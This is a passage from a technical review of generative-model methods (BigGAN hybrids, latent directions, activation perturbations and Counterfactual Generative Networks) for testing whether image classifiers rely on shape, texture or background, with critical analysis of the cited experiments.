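Suppose two classifiers each label 100 pictures of teddy bears in trees. The first labels 80 as "teddy", 5 as "koala" and 15 as some other class. The second labels 80 as "koala", 5 as "teddy" and 15 as some other class. Both have a recognition rate of 80%, even though the first relies mostly on the object and the second mostly on the tree.

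The same thing happens if we apply the definition to the three hybrids in the table. ResNet-V2-50 labelled all of them "koala", so its most recognised class has a rate of 100%. The other three classifiers each gave their more frequent label twice, for a rate of 67%. ResNet-V2-50 would therefore rank first, although it never recognised the toy. The definition could also mean that a hybrid counts if the classifier gives it either original class. All four classifiers would then score 100%, because every label in the table is "koala" or "teddy".

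Under either reading, the rate cannot separate reliance on the object from reliance on the background. It is closer to a measure of whether a hybrid still looks like one of its two sources. Inception-ResNet-V2 may do better at Gblocks 5 and 6 because it is more robust to damage from the edit, or because it is less likely to predict a third class. Either explanation would be useful to know, but wouldn't imply that the tree has no effect on the model's predictions.

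The rise in the rate towards the output is also weak evidence of what the classifiers rely on. An edit near the output leaves both the object and the background of Original 1 almost intact, so a classifier that relied entirely on backgrounds would recognise the picture as easily as one that relied entirely on objects.

The measurement would be informative if the experimenter recorded which original supplied the object in each hybrid and reported three rates: how often the classifier chose the object's class, the background's class and any other class. The experimenter would also need the classifier's labels for the two unedited pictures, because if it already mislabelled the teddy bear in its usual surroundings, the tree did not cause the error. The change in the classifier's answer between the unedited picture and the hybrid would then measure what it relies on.

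Besserve and colleagues also suggest that different classifiers rely on different aspects of a picture, such as the background or the object. The table is consistent with this, since the classifiers all received the same three pictures and disagreed on two of them. But they could also have disagreed because they relied on different features of the toy itself, such as the colour of its fur or its outline. In the published abstract, Besserve and colleagues claim only that the method opens the way to automated tests of robustness, and the experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of that idea than as a comparison of four classifiers.

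### Entropy and the case for texture

For one classifier, ResNet-V2-50, Besserve and colleagues also measured how undecided it was about each hybrid. They took its probabilities for the ten classes that ranked highest across all the hybrids, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed their entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the rescaled probability of class k. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 if "teddy" and "koala" each have half, and about 2.30 if all ten classes are equally likely.

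Entropy was much lower for koala and teddy hybrids made by swaps in the fourth Gblock than for those made in later Gblocks. In the sixth Gblock, the module that gave poorer images also gave higher entropy. The hybrids from the fourth Gblock render the object's texture well, so Besserve and colleagues suggest that texture is key to the classifier's decision.

This agrees with the finding of Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues that a similar network classified an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin as an elephant. However, their test put texture in conflict with shape, which the entropy analysis does not do. A hybrid with well-rendered texture may also have a clearer outline and fewer flaws, and any of these could make a classifier more certain.

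Another possible explanation is the generator's design. After a swap in the fourth Gblock, eight more blocks process the picture with the class label of Original 1. These blocks may change much of the object and its surroundings to match that class, which would leave fewer conflicting cues of any kind in the hybrid. The classifier would then be more certain even if it made no special use of texture.

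The cock and ostrich hybrids fit the texture explanation less well. Entropy was high for the module in the fifth Gblock that mixes the two birds' shapes, and Besserve and colleagues attribute this to the mixing. So the classifier's certainty seems to depend on shape as well, unless the plumage was also mixed.

Entropy also has the same limitation as the recognition rate, since a classifier that is certain of "koala" and one that is certain of "teddy" both have an entropy near 0. To test for reliance on texture, an experimenter would have to change the texture, keep the shape and background, and see how the label changed.

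### Moving the latent along a direction

A simpler kind of edit changes the generator's input and leaves its internal activations alone. The experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the latent and compares

G(z, c) with G(z + εh, c)

where c is the class label, h is the direction and ε is the size of the step. A random direction usually changes several things at once, so the difficulty lies in finding one that changes a single property.

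Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, let a program find the directions without specifying what they should do. They used a version of BigGAN with 120 latent numbers and looked for 120 directions. In each training step, the generator produces one picture from a random latent and another from the same latent after a step along one of the directions. A second network receives both pictures and has to work out which direction it was and how large the step was. Training adjusts the directions and this second network together to minimise

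L = L_class + 0.25 · L_size

where the first term penalises wrong guesses about the direction and the second penalises errors in the size of the step. The generator itself does not change. If two directions both zoomed in, the second network would confuse them, so training pushes the directions towards changes that are easy to tell apart.

Voynov and Babenko then asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed one easily described property. On average, 69% of the learned directions passed, compared with 66% of single latent numbers and 19% of random directions. The learned directions differed more from single latent numbers in what they controlled. Of the learned directions that people could interpret, 45% affected geometry, such as position or size, compared with 17% for single latent numbers, which mostly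 affected colour and texture.

One direction removes the background, turning the surroundings white as the step grows and leaving the object's pixels unchanged. Comparing a classifier's predictions before and after the step seems like a good way to test how much it relies on the background. Voynov and Babenko instead used the direction to generate training data for a network that finds the main object in a photograph. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they marked every pixel above 0.95 after the step as background and the rest as object. They discarded pictures in which the object took up less than 5% or more than half of the image.

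A network trained on these masks had a mean absolute error of 0.099 on ECSSD, a standard collection of photographs for this task. This is indirect evidence that the direction separates objects from backgrounds fairly well, at least in the pictures that were kept. Testing classifiers would need a stricter check, since a slight change to the object could alter the label without affecting the mask. White objects are a particular problem because the brightness rule would count them as background.

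A direction learned on one class can also work on others. In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) learned a BigGAN direction that removes the background from images of the bulbul, a songbird, and applied it to other classes.

An experimenter who already knows which property to change can work in the opposite order and look for a latent direction that controls it. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, chose horizontal position, vertical position and size. They took a picture from BigGAN, shifted or enlarged it slightly with ordinary image processing, and searched for a latent that reproduced the result. They repeated this in small steps because searching for the full change at once often stalled, and they discarded the 10% of latents that reproduced their targets least accurately. They then fitted a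 single direction so that a latent's position along it predicts the size of the change.

To check the result, they used a separate network to find the main object in each picture, then measured the object's centre and area. They could control position and size fairly precisely. A direction they fitted to ten classes together also worked for ten other classes.

Vertical position was harder to isolate. Most of the effect of all three directions came from the part of the latent that enters the generator first, but the vertical direction also depended more on a later part. Plumerault and colleagues suspect that the horizon is responsible. Shifting a whole picture upwards also moves its horizon, so the learned direction may also change the scenery. If a classifier's answer changes when a bird moves up, either the bird's position or the landscape could be the cause.

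A step in the latent is always a faithful edit, because the unedited generator produces the same image when given the new latent. But Voynov and Babenko trained with steps of up to 6, and the latent's component along any direction of length 1 is a standard normal number, which exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. The generator was trained on almost no such latents and would almost never receive them in ordinary use. We should therefore inspect strongly shifted images for damage, just as we would inspect hybrids.

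### Searching for a change that causes an error

Hybrids and latent directions do not depend on the classifier under test. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, instead used the classifier to design the edit. They worked with BigGAN-deep-512, a larger version for images of 512 by 512 pixels, and added small amounts to its internal activations at up to 18 points between latent and image:

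aᵢ′ = gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁′) + pᵢ ⊙ σᵢ

Here gᵢ is the i-th part of the generator, aᵢ₋₁′ is the edited output of the part before it, and pᵢ is the perturbation. The sign ⊙ means that each entry of pᵢ is multiplied by the matching entry of σᵢ, the usual spread of that activation, so a given value in pᵢ shifts any activation by the same multiple of its usual spread.

For each picture, they drew a wrong class at random and searched for a perturbation that would make the classifier choose it. At each step, the search uses the gradient to find the small changes to the activations that would most favour the wrong class, and applies them. It also limits the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The limit starts at 1 and grows after every step until the classifier chooses the wrong class. A larger final perturbation suggests a more robust classifier.

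In one example, the search edited an image of a volcano until the classifier labelled it "goldfish", though people would still call it a volcano. The search darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava, placed a rocky outcrop in the foreground and slightly changed the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud.

Five people judged whether each picture showed its intended class, and the majority decided. For each classifier and type of perturbation, they looked at about 192 unedited pictures and rejected about 53, more than a quarter, even though the classifier had given every picture its intended label. They then voted on whether the remaining pictures still showed the class after the perturbation.

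Dunn and colleagues compared two ordinary classifiers with two trained adversarially, meaning that they learned from pictures with tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. Three were versions of ResNet-50. The fourth, EfficientNet-B4, was the most accurate on ImageNet, at 85%. The average sizes of the perturbations that caused the chosen error were as follows.

| Classifier | All 18 points | First 6 | Middle 6 | Last 6 |
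|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (Engstrom) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training ("Fast") | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Perturbations at the last six points change fine details, such as the texture of a brick. To give the wrong class, the two adversarially trained networks needed perturbations at these points 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. (Dunn and colleagues write "lower" in their discussion, but their figures and conclusion require "higher".) Perturbations at the first six points change coarse features, such as the shape of a building. There, the adversarially trained networks gave the wrong class after perturbations about a third as large as those the ordinary ResNet-50 withstood.

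Dunn and colleagues propose that adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore fine details, which makes it depend more on coarse features. Those can be misleading too. For example, a classifier that no longer uses the texture of rock may rely more on the colour of the sky. The two adversarially trained networks are also less accurate overall, labelling only 55% to 58% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A general loss of accuracy would be a simpler explanation, but it wouldn't account for how much better these networks withstand fine changes.

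The sizes in the table may be too large, because the search evidently does not always find the smallest perturbation. A search over all 18 points can change only the middle six and leave the rest alone, so the smallest perturbation over all points can't be larger than the smallest over the middle six. Yet for three of the four classifiers, the average is about 36 for all points and about 22 for the middle six, which means the search can overshoot by a factor of at least about 1.6.

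The growing limit contributes to this. After each step the search multiplies the limit by 1.03 and adds 0.1, so it reaches 4.2 after about 19 steps and 36 after about 75. A classifier will therefore appear more robust if the search progresses slowly on it, even if a small perturbation would have been enough. The threefold gap for coarse features is larger than the overshoot we can detect, so it probably reflects a real difference between the classifiers.

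On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial training neither improved nor worsened robustness to coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues think this is because the coarse features of such simple images vary little. The harmful effect may therefore be specific to richer images like those in ImageNet.

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) tested whether this kind of search can find a known fault. They deliberately made classifiers tell two classes apart by an irrelevant feature, such as separating castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy or clear. Their search, restricted to the first six points, detected the planted faults, while existing methods did not. In earlier experiments, human judges found that about 80% of the edited pictures kept their original class.

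The koala and teddy experiment has no comparable check, because nobody knows from independent evidence how much any of the four classifiers relies on trees. An experimenter could create such a check by training a classifier to depend on backgrounds and testing whether it labels more of the hybrids "koala".

### How the edits compare

The methods differ in how much control the experimenter has over the change.

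| Edit | Held fixed | Who chooses the feature | How the edit arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | The channels outside the module in the edited layers, and the latent and label that enter later blocks | Clustering proposes modules, and a person interprets them | Values copied from another randomly generated picture |
| Latent direction | The class label and the rest of the latent | The experimenter, before or after finding the direction | The same kind of step for every picture |
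| Activation perturbation | The latent, the label and a limit on the total change | The search, within the layers that the experimenter allows | A search for a particular error |

The middle column of the table matters most for measuring reliance. With a latent direction for background removal, the experimenter knows in advance what should change and can check whether it did. A module needs more interpretation because it may control both the scenery and the colour of the fur. Dunn and colleagues' search can change the sky, the lava and the rocks together, which can make it hard to tell which change led the classifier to choose "goldfish". Restricting the search to certain layers narrows the cause only to coarse or fine features.

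The last column determines whether we can use the results to estimate how often a classifier fails. If an experimenter made 1,000 hybrids at random and a classifier got 300 of them wrong, we could estimate its error rate for hybrids of that kind at about 30%. For every classifier, the search by Dunn and colleagues found a suitable perturbation for more than 80% of the pictures. But this is the share of pictures with at least one harmful perturbation within reach of the search, not the classifier's error rate.

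If only one in a million small perturbations of a picture causes an error, someone who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 99.9% chance of finding none. A search that follows the gradient could still find one in about a hundred steps, which took Dunn and colleagues roughly a minute per picture. The search's 80% success rate could therefore come from a classifier that fails on one in a million small perturbations or from one that fails on half of them.

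The difference hardly matters to someone defending against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can run the search too. But Dunn and colleagues want to know how classifiers will handle changes they might plausibly meet in use, so the frequency of errors is important. Testing random perturbations of the same size as those the search found would help to estimate it. If randomly drawn perturbations of size 33 at the first six points rarely changed the label, the adversarially trained classifiers' weakness to coarse changes would still be real, but an ordinary user might almost never encounter it.

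## Generating shape, texture and background separately

BigGAN takes a single class label, so an experimenter can't directly use it to generate an ostrich with the surface of a strawberry. A search through its internal channels may not find a module that controls only the surface. Sauer and Geiger therefore changed the generator. Their Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) has separate networks for the object's outline, its surface and the background, and each takes its own class label. They call these networks independent mechanisms because changing one leaves the others unchanged.

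### Three networks and a formula

All three networks start as copies of the trained BigGAN-deep-256, and further training adapts each copy to its task. Each receives a class label y and a latent u, which Sauer and Geiger call the noise. The shape network produces a mask m, a grid of numbers that are near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The texture network produces a picture f in which the object's surface fills the whole frame. The background network produces a scene b without the object. A fixed formula, the composer, then combines them pixel by pixel:

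x = m·f + (1 − m)·b

For a pixel near the edge of the ostrich, the texture network might produce strawberry red, with values of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, while the background network produces sea blue, (0.1, 0.4, 0.7). The pixel is strawberry red if its mask value m is 1 and sea blue if m is 0. If m is 0.75, its red value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and the same calculation gives 0.175 for green and 0.25 for blue. If sand, (0.9, 0.8, 0.6), replaces the sea, a pixel with a mask value of 1 does not change, while the pixel at 0.75 becomes (0.825, 0.275, 0.225).

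One of Sauer and Geiger's examples uses the labels ostrich for shape, strawberry for texture and diving for background. The shape network turns "ostrich" and the latent into the outline of a long-necked bird. The texture network fills a frame with red, seeded skin, and the background network produces an underwater scene, which should not include a diver. The composer cuts the bird's shape out of the strawberry texture and places it over the underwater scene.

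With 1,000 possible labels for each network, there are 1000³, or a billion, combinations. In 1,000 of them all three labels agree, and in another 2,997,000 exactly two agree, as in an ostrich with its own plumage in a diving scene. The remaining 99.7% have three different labels. Random labels therefore rarely isolate a single cue, so an experimenter who wants to test one has to choose the labels deliberately.

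The composer isolates a change more cleanly than a BigGAN hybrid can. In a hybrid, the later Gblocks process the copied and kept values together, so a new background can also alter the bird. In a CGN, a new background label changes only b, so the pixels where the mask is 1 stay the same.

But the composer also cuts and pastes, so it can't cast the ostrich's shadow on the seabed or tint its feathers with blue light. The CGN therefore loses much of the advantage of generating an object and its surroundings in one computation.

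### Training on BigGAN's own pictures

Sauer and Geiger train the ImageNet version of the CGN to match pictures from a fourth copy of BigGAN, whose weights stay fixed, rather than photographs. In each training step, all four copies receive the same latent and the same label, such as "ostrich". The fixed copy generates an ordinary picture of an ostrich, and training adjusts the other three so that their combined output comes close to it. Sauer and Geiger also considered training the composites against photographs, with a discriminator, but found that this worked only for simple images such as digits.

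Sauer and Geiger add further losses, quantities that training is meant to reduce, because matching the target isn't enough to separate the parts. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the texture network can reproduce the whole target by itself. Even with a sensible mask, the composer multiplies f by zero outside the object and b by zero inside it, so comparing the result with the target doesn't affect what the networks put in those hidden regions. A counterfactual image may reveal them, because a new mask can uncover different parts of both pictures.

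| Loss | Weight | What it penalises | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, by pixel | 100 | Colour differences between composite and target | Parts that do not combine into the target picture |
| Reconstruction, perceptual | 5 | Differences in the features that a trained classifier computes | Composites with roughly the right colours but the wrong details |
| Mask entropy | 300 | Mask values between 0 and 1 | Half-transparent objects |
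| Mask size | 500 | Masks that are too small or too large | One network producing the whole picture |
| Texture | 5 | Differences between f and patches of the object | Scenery in the texture picture |
| Background | 2,000 | Eye-catching objects in b | An object that stays in the background |

Training minimises a weighted sum of the six losses. The losses are on different scales, so the weights do not rank them by importance. In the printed formulas, for example, the mask entropy is a sum over all 65,536 pixels, while the mask size is an average.

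The perceptual loss uses VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier. Sauer and Geiger use a version of this loss that compares which of the classifier's features tend to occur together, regardless of where they appear in the image. The pixel loss adds the missing information about position.

### Outline, surface and scenery

The shape network's BigGAN copy first produces a colour picture, called the pre-mask. U2-Net, a network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture, then turns the pre-mask into a mask. U2-Net was trained on 10,553 photographs in which people had marked the main object. It has no information about classes, so in a picture of an elephant it may also mark part of a tree. As the shape network trains, the BigGAN copy learns to exaggerate the elephant's features, which makes the elephant stand out and the mask fit it more closely.

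The entropy loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. For one pixel it is

−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

This is 1 when m is 0.5, about 0.81 when m is 0.75, and 0 when m is 0 or 1. Without such a penalty, a half-transparent ostrich over a picture of the same ostrich could match the target perfectly, but neither picture would show only texture or only background.

For the texture loss, the program takes 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from the composite where the mask is closest to 1. It arranges them in a 6 by 6 grid and enlarges the grid from 90 by 90 pixels to 256 by 256. The loss is the difference between VGG16's features for this grid and for f. Outside the object, where reconstruction has no effect on f, the object's texture gradually replaces the surroundings. Inside the object, f also has to match the target, so much of the original animal remains.

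The enlargement makes each patch about 2.8 times as wide, or roughly 43 pixels across, so a strawberry's seeds are nearly three times as large in the grid as on the original strawberry. The loss may favour a coarser surface than the object has, at least outside the original outline.

The background network has to remove the object and fill the gap. Sauer and Geiger rejected standard inpainting tools because the classical ones slowed training too much and the neural ones worked poorly on generated images. Instead, they pass the background image b through a U2-Net with fixed weights and train the BigGAN copy to make the predicted object as faint as possible. During training, the object shrinks and finally disappears. They attribute this to BigGAN already being able to generate realistic scenery, so the copy mostly has to unlearn the object.

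### A misprint in the mask-size loss

The mask-size loss is meant to keep the object between 10% and 90% of the picture. Writing m̄ for the average mask value, the formula that Sauer and Geiger print is

max(0, 0.1 − m̄) + max(0, m̄ − 0.1)

At least one of the two terms is always zero, and their sum is just |m̄ − 0.1|, the distance between the average and 0.1. This loss is smallest when the object covers exactly a tenth of the picture. If the object covers 30%, the loss is 0.2, or 100 after multiplication by the weight. The interval in the text would require

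max(0, 0.1 − m̄) + max(0, m̄ − 0.9)

which is zero anywhere between 10% and 90%.

The printed version is probably a misprint. In the finished model the masks average about 0.3, well inside the interval. This isn't proof, because the reconstruction loss could keep the masks at that size even if the mask-size loss were pulling them towards 0.1. *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”* (Bagad, Hilders and colleagues, 2022), which repeated many of the original experiments, reprints the formula without correcting it. Without a check against the released code, we can only say that the interval is the more likely reading.

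### What training costs

Sauer and Geiger report that they can train the whole CGN within 12 hours on a single NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Training BigGAN took up to 48 hours on 512 cores of Google's specialised hardware. But the CGN starts from BigGAN's weights, so the 12 hours are in addition to BigGAN's training time.

Others who ran the released code on the same type of card expected training to take much longer. In *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) estimated 167 hours, based on 1.2 million iterations at half a second each, and elsewhere in the paper more than 200 hours, so they did not train the ImageNet version. Bagad and colleagues also estimated more than 200 hours with the default settings, but found another configuration file in the code that reduced the time to about 20 hours.

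Twelve hours seems short given the batch size. The program processes one image at a time and changes the weights only after every 4,000 images, which Sauer and Geiger found crucial for useful updates. At half a second per image, it would process 86,400 images in 12 hours, enough for 21 updates, while 1.2 million images would give 300. Sauer and Geiger may have had faster code or used smaller batches, or a few dozen updates may be enough when all the networks are already trained. Since 12 hours and 20 hours are fairly close, the published model probably wasn't trained with the default settings.

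Running the CGN also takes a lot of computation, because every composite requires three BigGAN copies and U2-Net. *SKDCGN* (2022), a follow-up, tries to shrink these oversized networks through distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one.

### Removing one loss at a time

Sauer and Geiger tested whether every loss is necessary by training the CGN without each in turn. They measured the composites' Inception Score and the average mask value. Here "shape" covers both mask losses, and "reconstruction" covers both comparisons with the target.

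| Loss removed | Inception Score | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Unmodified BigGAN | 202.9 | – |

(The original table has a percent sign after the mask values, but they are fractions.)

The Inception Score alone would be misleading. Without the texture loss, the composites score almost as high as BigGAN's own pictures, but only because the mask covers 90% of the frame and the texture network produces nearly everything. Without the background loss, the mask shrinks to 10% and the background network produces most of the image. Both versions generate good pictures but would be useless for making counterfactuals, such as an ostrich on the seabed.

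The other two removals damage the images themselves. Without the shape losses, the masks are partly transparent and cover only parts of the object, so the texture and background blend. Without the reconstruction loss, each network can minimize its own loss, but nothing makes the three outputs combine into a coherent image.

The value of 0.9 is also evidence of the misprint. A mask covering 90% of the picture would add 0.8 × 500 = 400 to the total loss under the printed formula, so training would push the mask strongly away from that size, but it would add nothing under the interval version. The two collapsed masks, at 0.9 and 0.1, also sit at the ends of the interval. However, Bagad and colleagues got 0.4 instead of 0.9 when they repeated the run without the texture loss, which weakens this evidence.

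Sauer and Geiger conclude that each loss is necessary and that the networks have to be trained jointly. The table supports the first claim reasonably well, though they chose the weights for the complete set of losses, and removing one might have required different weights. The table doesn't test the second claim, because it has no version with the three networks trained separately. It also omits the simplest alternative, cutting objects out of BigGAN's pictures with U2-Net and pasting them onto other pictures.

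Sauer and Geiger computed both measures only for composites whose three labels agree. They judged the counterfactual images, which matter most here, by eye, because they consider the Inception Score unsuitable for images that don't look like any natural class. The average mask value can reveal a collapse, but it can't show whether a mask follows the object, since a plain disc covering 30% of every picture would also average 0.3. Comparing the masks with outlines that people drew on the same pictures would be a better test.

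### Where the separation fails

When an object is small, the patches used to train the texture network include too much background. Suppose a bird in the sky covers 10 by 10 pixels. A patch of 15 by 15 pixels around it contains 225 pixels, of which at least 125 are sky, so more than half of the "bird texture" is blue. Sauer and Geiger observed this problem and suggest adapting the patch size to the object. Bagad and colleagues saw the same mixing of object and background with kites (the birds of prey) against the sky and with skiers on snow.

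In some classes the mixing can remove the subject. Ankit and colleagues found that the released model's images labelled "cliff dwelling" or "American chameleon" could have no visible subject. A chameleon resembles its surroundings and a cliff dwelling is part of them, which may be why a network trained to find eye-catching objects has difficulty with both.

The background network sometimes leaves traces of the object behind, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger say that this doesn't matter for counterfactual images because a different object will cover the trace, but the new object must be in the right place and large enough to do so. If a dog covered half of the original picture and a teapot covers 15% of the new one, at least 35% of the picture is scenery that the background network had to invent where the dog used to be, and any snout there would be visible. If a classifier then labelled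 the picture "dog", we might conclude that it had relied on the background when it had recognised part of a dog.

The composites are also less realistic than BigGAN's own pictures, as the drop in Inception Score from 202.9 to 130.2 suggests. The size of the loss is uncertain because the score depends on the number of images used, which Sauer and Geiger don't state. Ankit and colleagues found that the released model's score levelled off at 198 as they added images. The score doesn't cover counterfactual images, but Bagad and colleagues found those "highly unrealistic", though their shape, texture and background were easy to recognise.

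Sauer and Geiger attribute the loss of realism to the extra constraints and the simple composer, and they propose adding a small network after the composer to refine the result. The network might add the missing shadows, but it could also change the ostrich whenever the background changed, so the experimenter would lose the guarantee that pixels inside the mask stay the same.

The composites can improve on BigGAN's original images by correcting errors in shape. BigGAN sometimes gives an elephant eight legs, and in some cases the extra legs disappear in the composite. Sauer and Geiger suggest that the shape network learns a general outline for each class and removes such exceptions. If so, it may also remove real variety, such as unusual poses.

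Bagad and colleagues also report that the CGN reproduces complicated surfaces poorly, such as the grid of a crossword puzzle, and can't handle crowded scenes where no single object stands out, such as a confectionery shop. They call this evidence anecdotal, and none of these papers reports how often any of the failures occurs. Sauer and Geiger show separate masks, textures and backgrounds in an appendix, but those pictures aren't a reliable guide to how often the CGN fails. They truncated the latents more strongly for the appendix than for training classifiers, so its pictures are probably more typical of their classes than the ones the classifiers received.

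### Silhouettes and patches

Shape has a narrower meaning in the CGN than in the work of Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, who included the contours inside an object's outline. A mask with values of 0 and 1 is only a silhouette, so it records the outline of a teddy bear's head but not its eyes, its muzzle or the line where an arm crosses the belly.

Most people would recognise an ostrich or a teapot from its silhouette. But an orange and a baseball have the same round outline, and many of the dog breeds in ImageNet differ more in their coats and faces than in their outlines. A classifier that doesn't label an orange-shaped baseball "orange" may be able to use shape but have too little shape information to identify an orange. The outline of a valley, another ImageNet class, is hard even to imagine, because a valley is scenery rather than a distinct object.

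The missing contours partly reappear in the texture. Sauer and Geiger's version for handwritten digits has a layer that cuts the texture into squares and rearranges them at random. They left this layer out for ImageNet because they wanted the texture network to preserve local structure, such as the position of an eye. An ImageNet texture can therefore contain an eye or part of a face.

One of the CGN's counterfactual images combines the shape of a school bus with the texture of a panda. If a panda's eye appears on the side of the bus and a classifier outputs "panda", that output counts as reliance on texture under the CGN's labels. Under the definition of Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, however, the eye's contours are part of the panda's shape. The CGN's labels therefore make classifiers look more dependent on texture, and less on shape, than the older definition would. An experimenter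 could reduce the problem by shuffling small squares of the finished texture picture and checking whether the classifier still outputs "panda".

The texture also depends on what VGG16 can detect. If two surfaces look different to a person but produce the same features in VGG16, the texture loss is the same for both. This complicates using the images to test ImageNet classifiers, because one such classifier influenced the textures.

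### The same latent or new ones

Sauer and Geiger describe two ways of handling the latent, and the choice determines whether a CGN image is a counterfactual in the causal sense. In their definition and the caption of their model diagram, they draw one latent and keep it while changing the labels. When they describe how they generate images after training, they draw a new latent as well as a new label for each network. In a blog post, their research group, the Autonomous Vision Group, follows the definition by taking one image, considering how it would look with the texture of a cheetah, and changing only the texture network's label.

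The difference is easiest to see with the three inputs written out. An ordinary ostrich picture is

x = C(shape(ostrich, u), texture(ostrich, u), background(ostrich, u))

where C is the composer. With the latent fixed and a new background label, it becomes

x′ = C(shape(ostrich, u), texture(ostrich, u), background(diving, u))

The mask and the texture are the same as before, so this is the same ostrich in the same pose, under water. If a classifier labels the two pictures differently, the background must have caused the change, apart from any traces of the old object in it. With new latents for every network, the result is

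x″ = C(shape(ostrich, u₁), texture(ostrich, u₂), background(diving, u₃))

which is a different ostrich. A large collection of such pictures shows what an intervention on the background does on average. It does not show how the first picture would have looked, so only the procedure with a fixed latent meets the definition of a counterfactual.

The parts of the image that are supposed to stay the same need to keep both their label and their latent. But the experimenter can safely draw a new latent for the background network alone, because the mask and texture don't change. This places the original ostrich in a different diving scene.

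Giving the networks different latents also affects image quality. In training, the three networks always shared one latent, so the texture image had the ostrich's eye where the mask had its head. If the mask comes from u₁ and the texture from u₂, the eye may end up on the neck or outside the outline, even when both labels are "ostrich". A classifier could fail on such an image because the parts don't fit together. To separate this effect from that of a new class, an experimenter could first change only one network's latent and record how much the classifier's answer changes.

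Sauer and Geiger report that reusing the same latent for several images works better for training classifiers than generating one image from each latent, perhaps because several versions of the same picture make it clearer which part matters. Measuring what a classifier relies on requires matched pairs of images, so the latent must stay the same for the parts that are not being changed.

Keeping the latent fixed is of little use if the shape, texture and background labels all change. A picture of a strawberry-skinned ostrich under water may come from the same latent as a picture of a school bus, but the two have nothing visible in common, so an experimenter can't tell which change caused a difference in the classifier's answers.

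### Direct control and its price

Sauer and Geiger write that Besserve and colleagues' method does not allow direct control of image attributes. This criticism is fair, because Besserve and colleagues had to search for a module that changed only the scene, whereas the user of a CGN enters three labels.

Sauer and Geiger also claim that searches for directions in BigGAN's latent space can't produce counterfactual images. Voynov and Babenko found a direction that removes the background, so the claim is too strong if it covers any image with only one thing changed. But Sauer and Geiger are mainly interested in images that combine different classes. Moving through the latent space doesn't change the single class label BigGAN is given, so it is unlikely to give an ostrich the skin of a strawberry.

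The CGN lets the experimenter choose the class of each part, but not the ostrich's pose or size, which depend on the latent. Changing those would require another search for directions, this time in the shape network.

Sauer and Geiger can control shape, texture and background separately because they specify in advance that an image consists of these three parts, that none of them affects the others, and that a fixed formula combines them. They acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than most work on disentanglement makes, and that it breaks down for images with several objects or for medical images, where there may be no clear foreground.

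They also use more human labelling than their summary suggests. They say the only supervision comes from class labels and "certain inductive biases", but those biases include U2-Net, which learned from thousands of photographs with hand-marked objects. They compare their model with MixNMatch, an earlier generator that separates background, shape, pose and texture but needs a box around each object and covers one category, such as birds, at a time. The CGN covers all 1,000 classes without anyone having to mark objects in ImageNet. However, it still depends on objects that people marked in other images, and its errors will partly reflect which parts of an image U2-Net picks out as prominent.

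Besserve and colleagues investigated whether a generator develops separable parts without being designed to, and they might have found none. A CGN has separate parts for shape, texture and background whatever images it is trained on, because Sauer and Geiger built it that way, so its success is not evidence that the three are separate in BigGAN or in photographs. This matters less for testing classifiers, as long as each image matches its labels. Anyone can confirm that for an ostrich on the seabed, but a composite labelled "cliff dwelling" may contain no dwelling that a classifier could be expected to find.

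## Measuring reliance on shape, texture and background

A CGN can generate an underwater image of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry, and a classifier will give that image one of 1,000 labels. To measure what the classifier relies on, we have to summarize many such labels as a number. The same classifier can show a clear texture bias or a clear shape bias, depending on what we count.

### A factorial test

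Statisticians call an experiment factorial when it varies several factors and combines their values freely. Here the factors are the class of the shape, S, the class of the texture, T, and the class of the background, B. The experimenter draws the three labels independently, generates the picture and records the classifier's answer, A. The results are three match rates:

P(A = S), P(A = T), P(A = B)

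Because the labels are independent, these rates have a known baseline. If all K classes are equally likely and the classifier ignores the background, its answer matches B with probability 1/K, or 0.1% for 1,000 classes. A background match rate of 10% over many pictures would therefore be clear evidence that the classifier uses the background. In photographs, the labels mostly agree, since ostriches, for example, tend to appear in their usual habitat, so even a classifier that ignored the background would tend to match it.

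Suppose we test three invented classifiers on 100 pictures in which all three labels differ.

| Classifier | Shape | Texture | Background | None of these | Shape ÷ (shape + texture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 36 | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| Y | 8 | 12 | 2 | 78 | 40% |
| Z | 24 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 80% |

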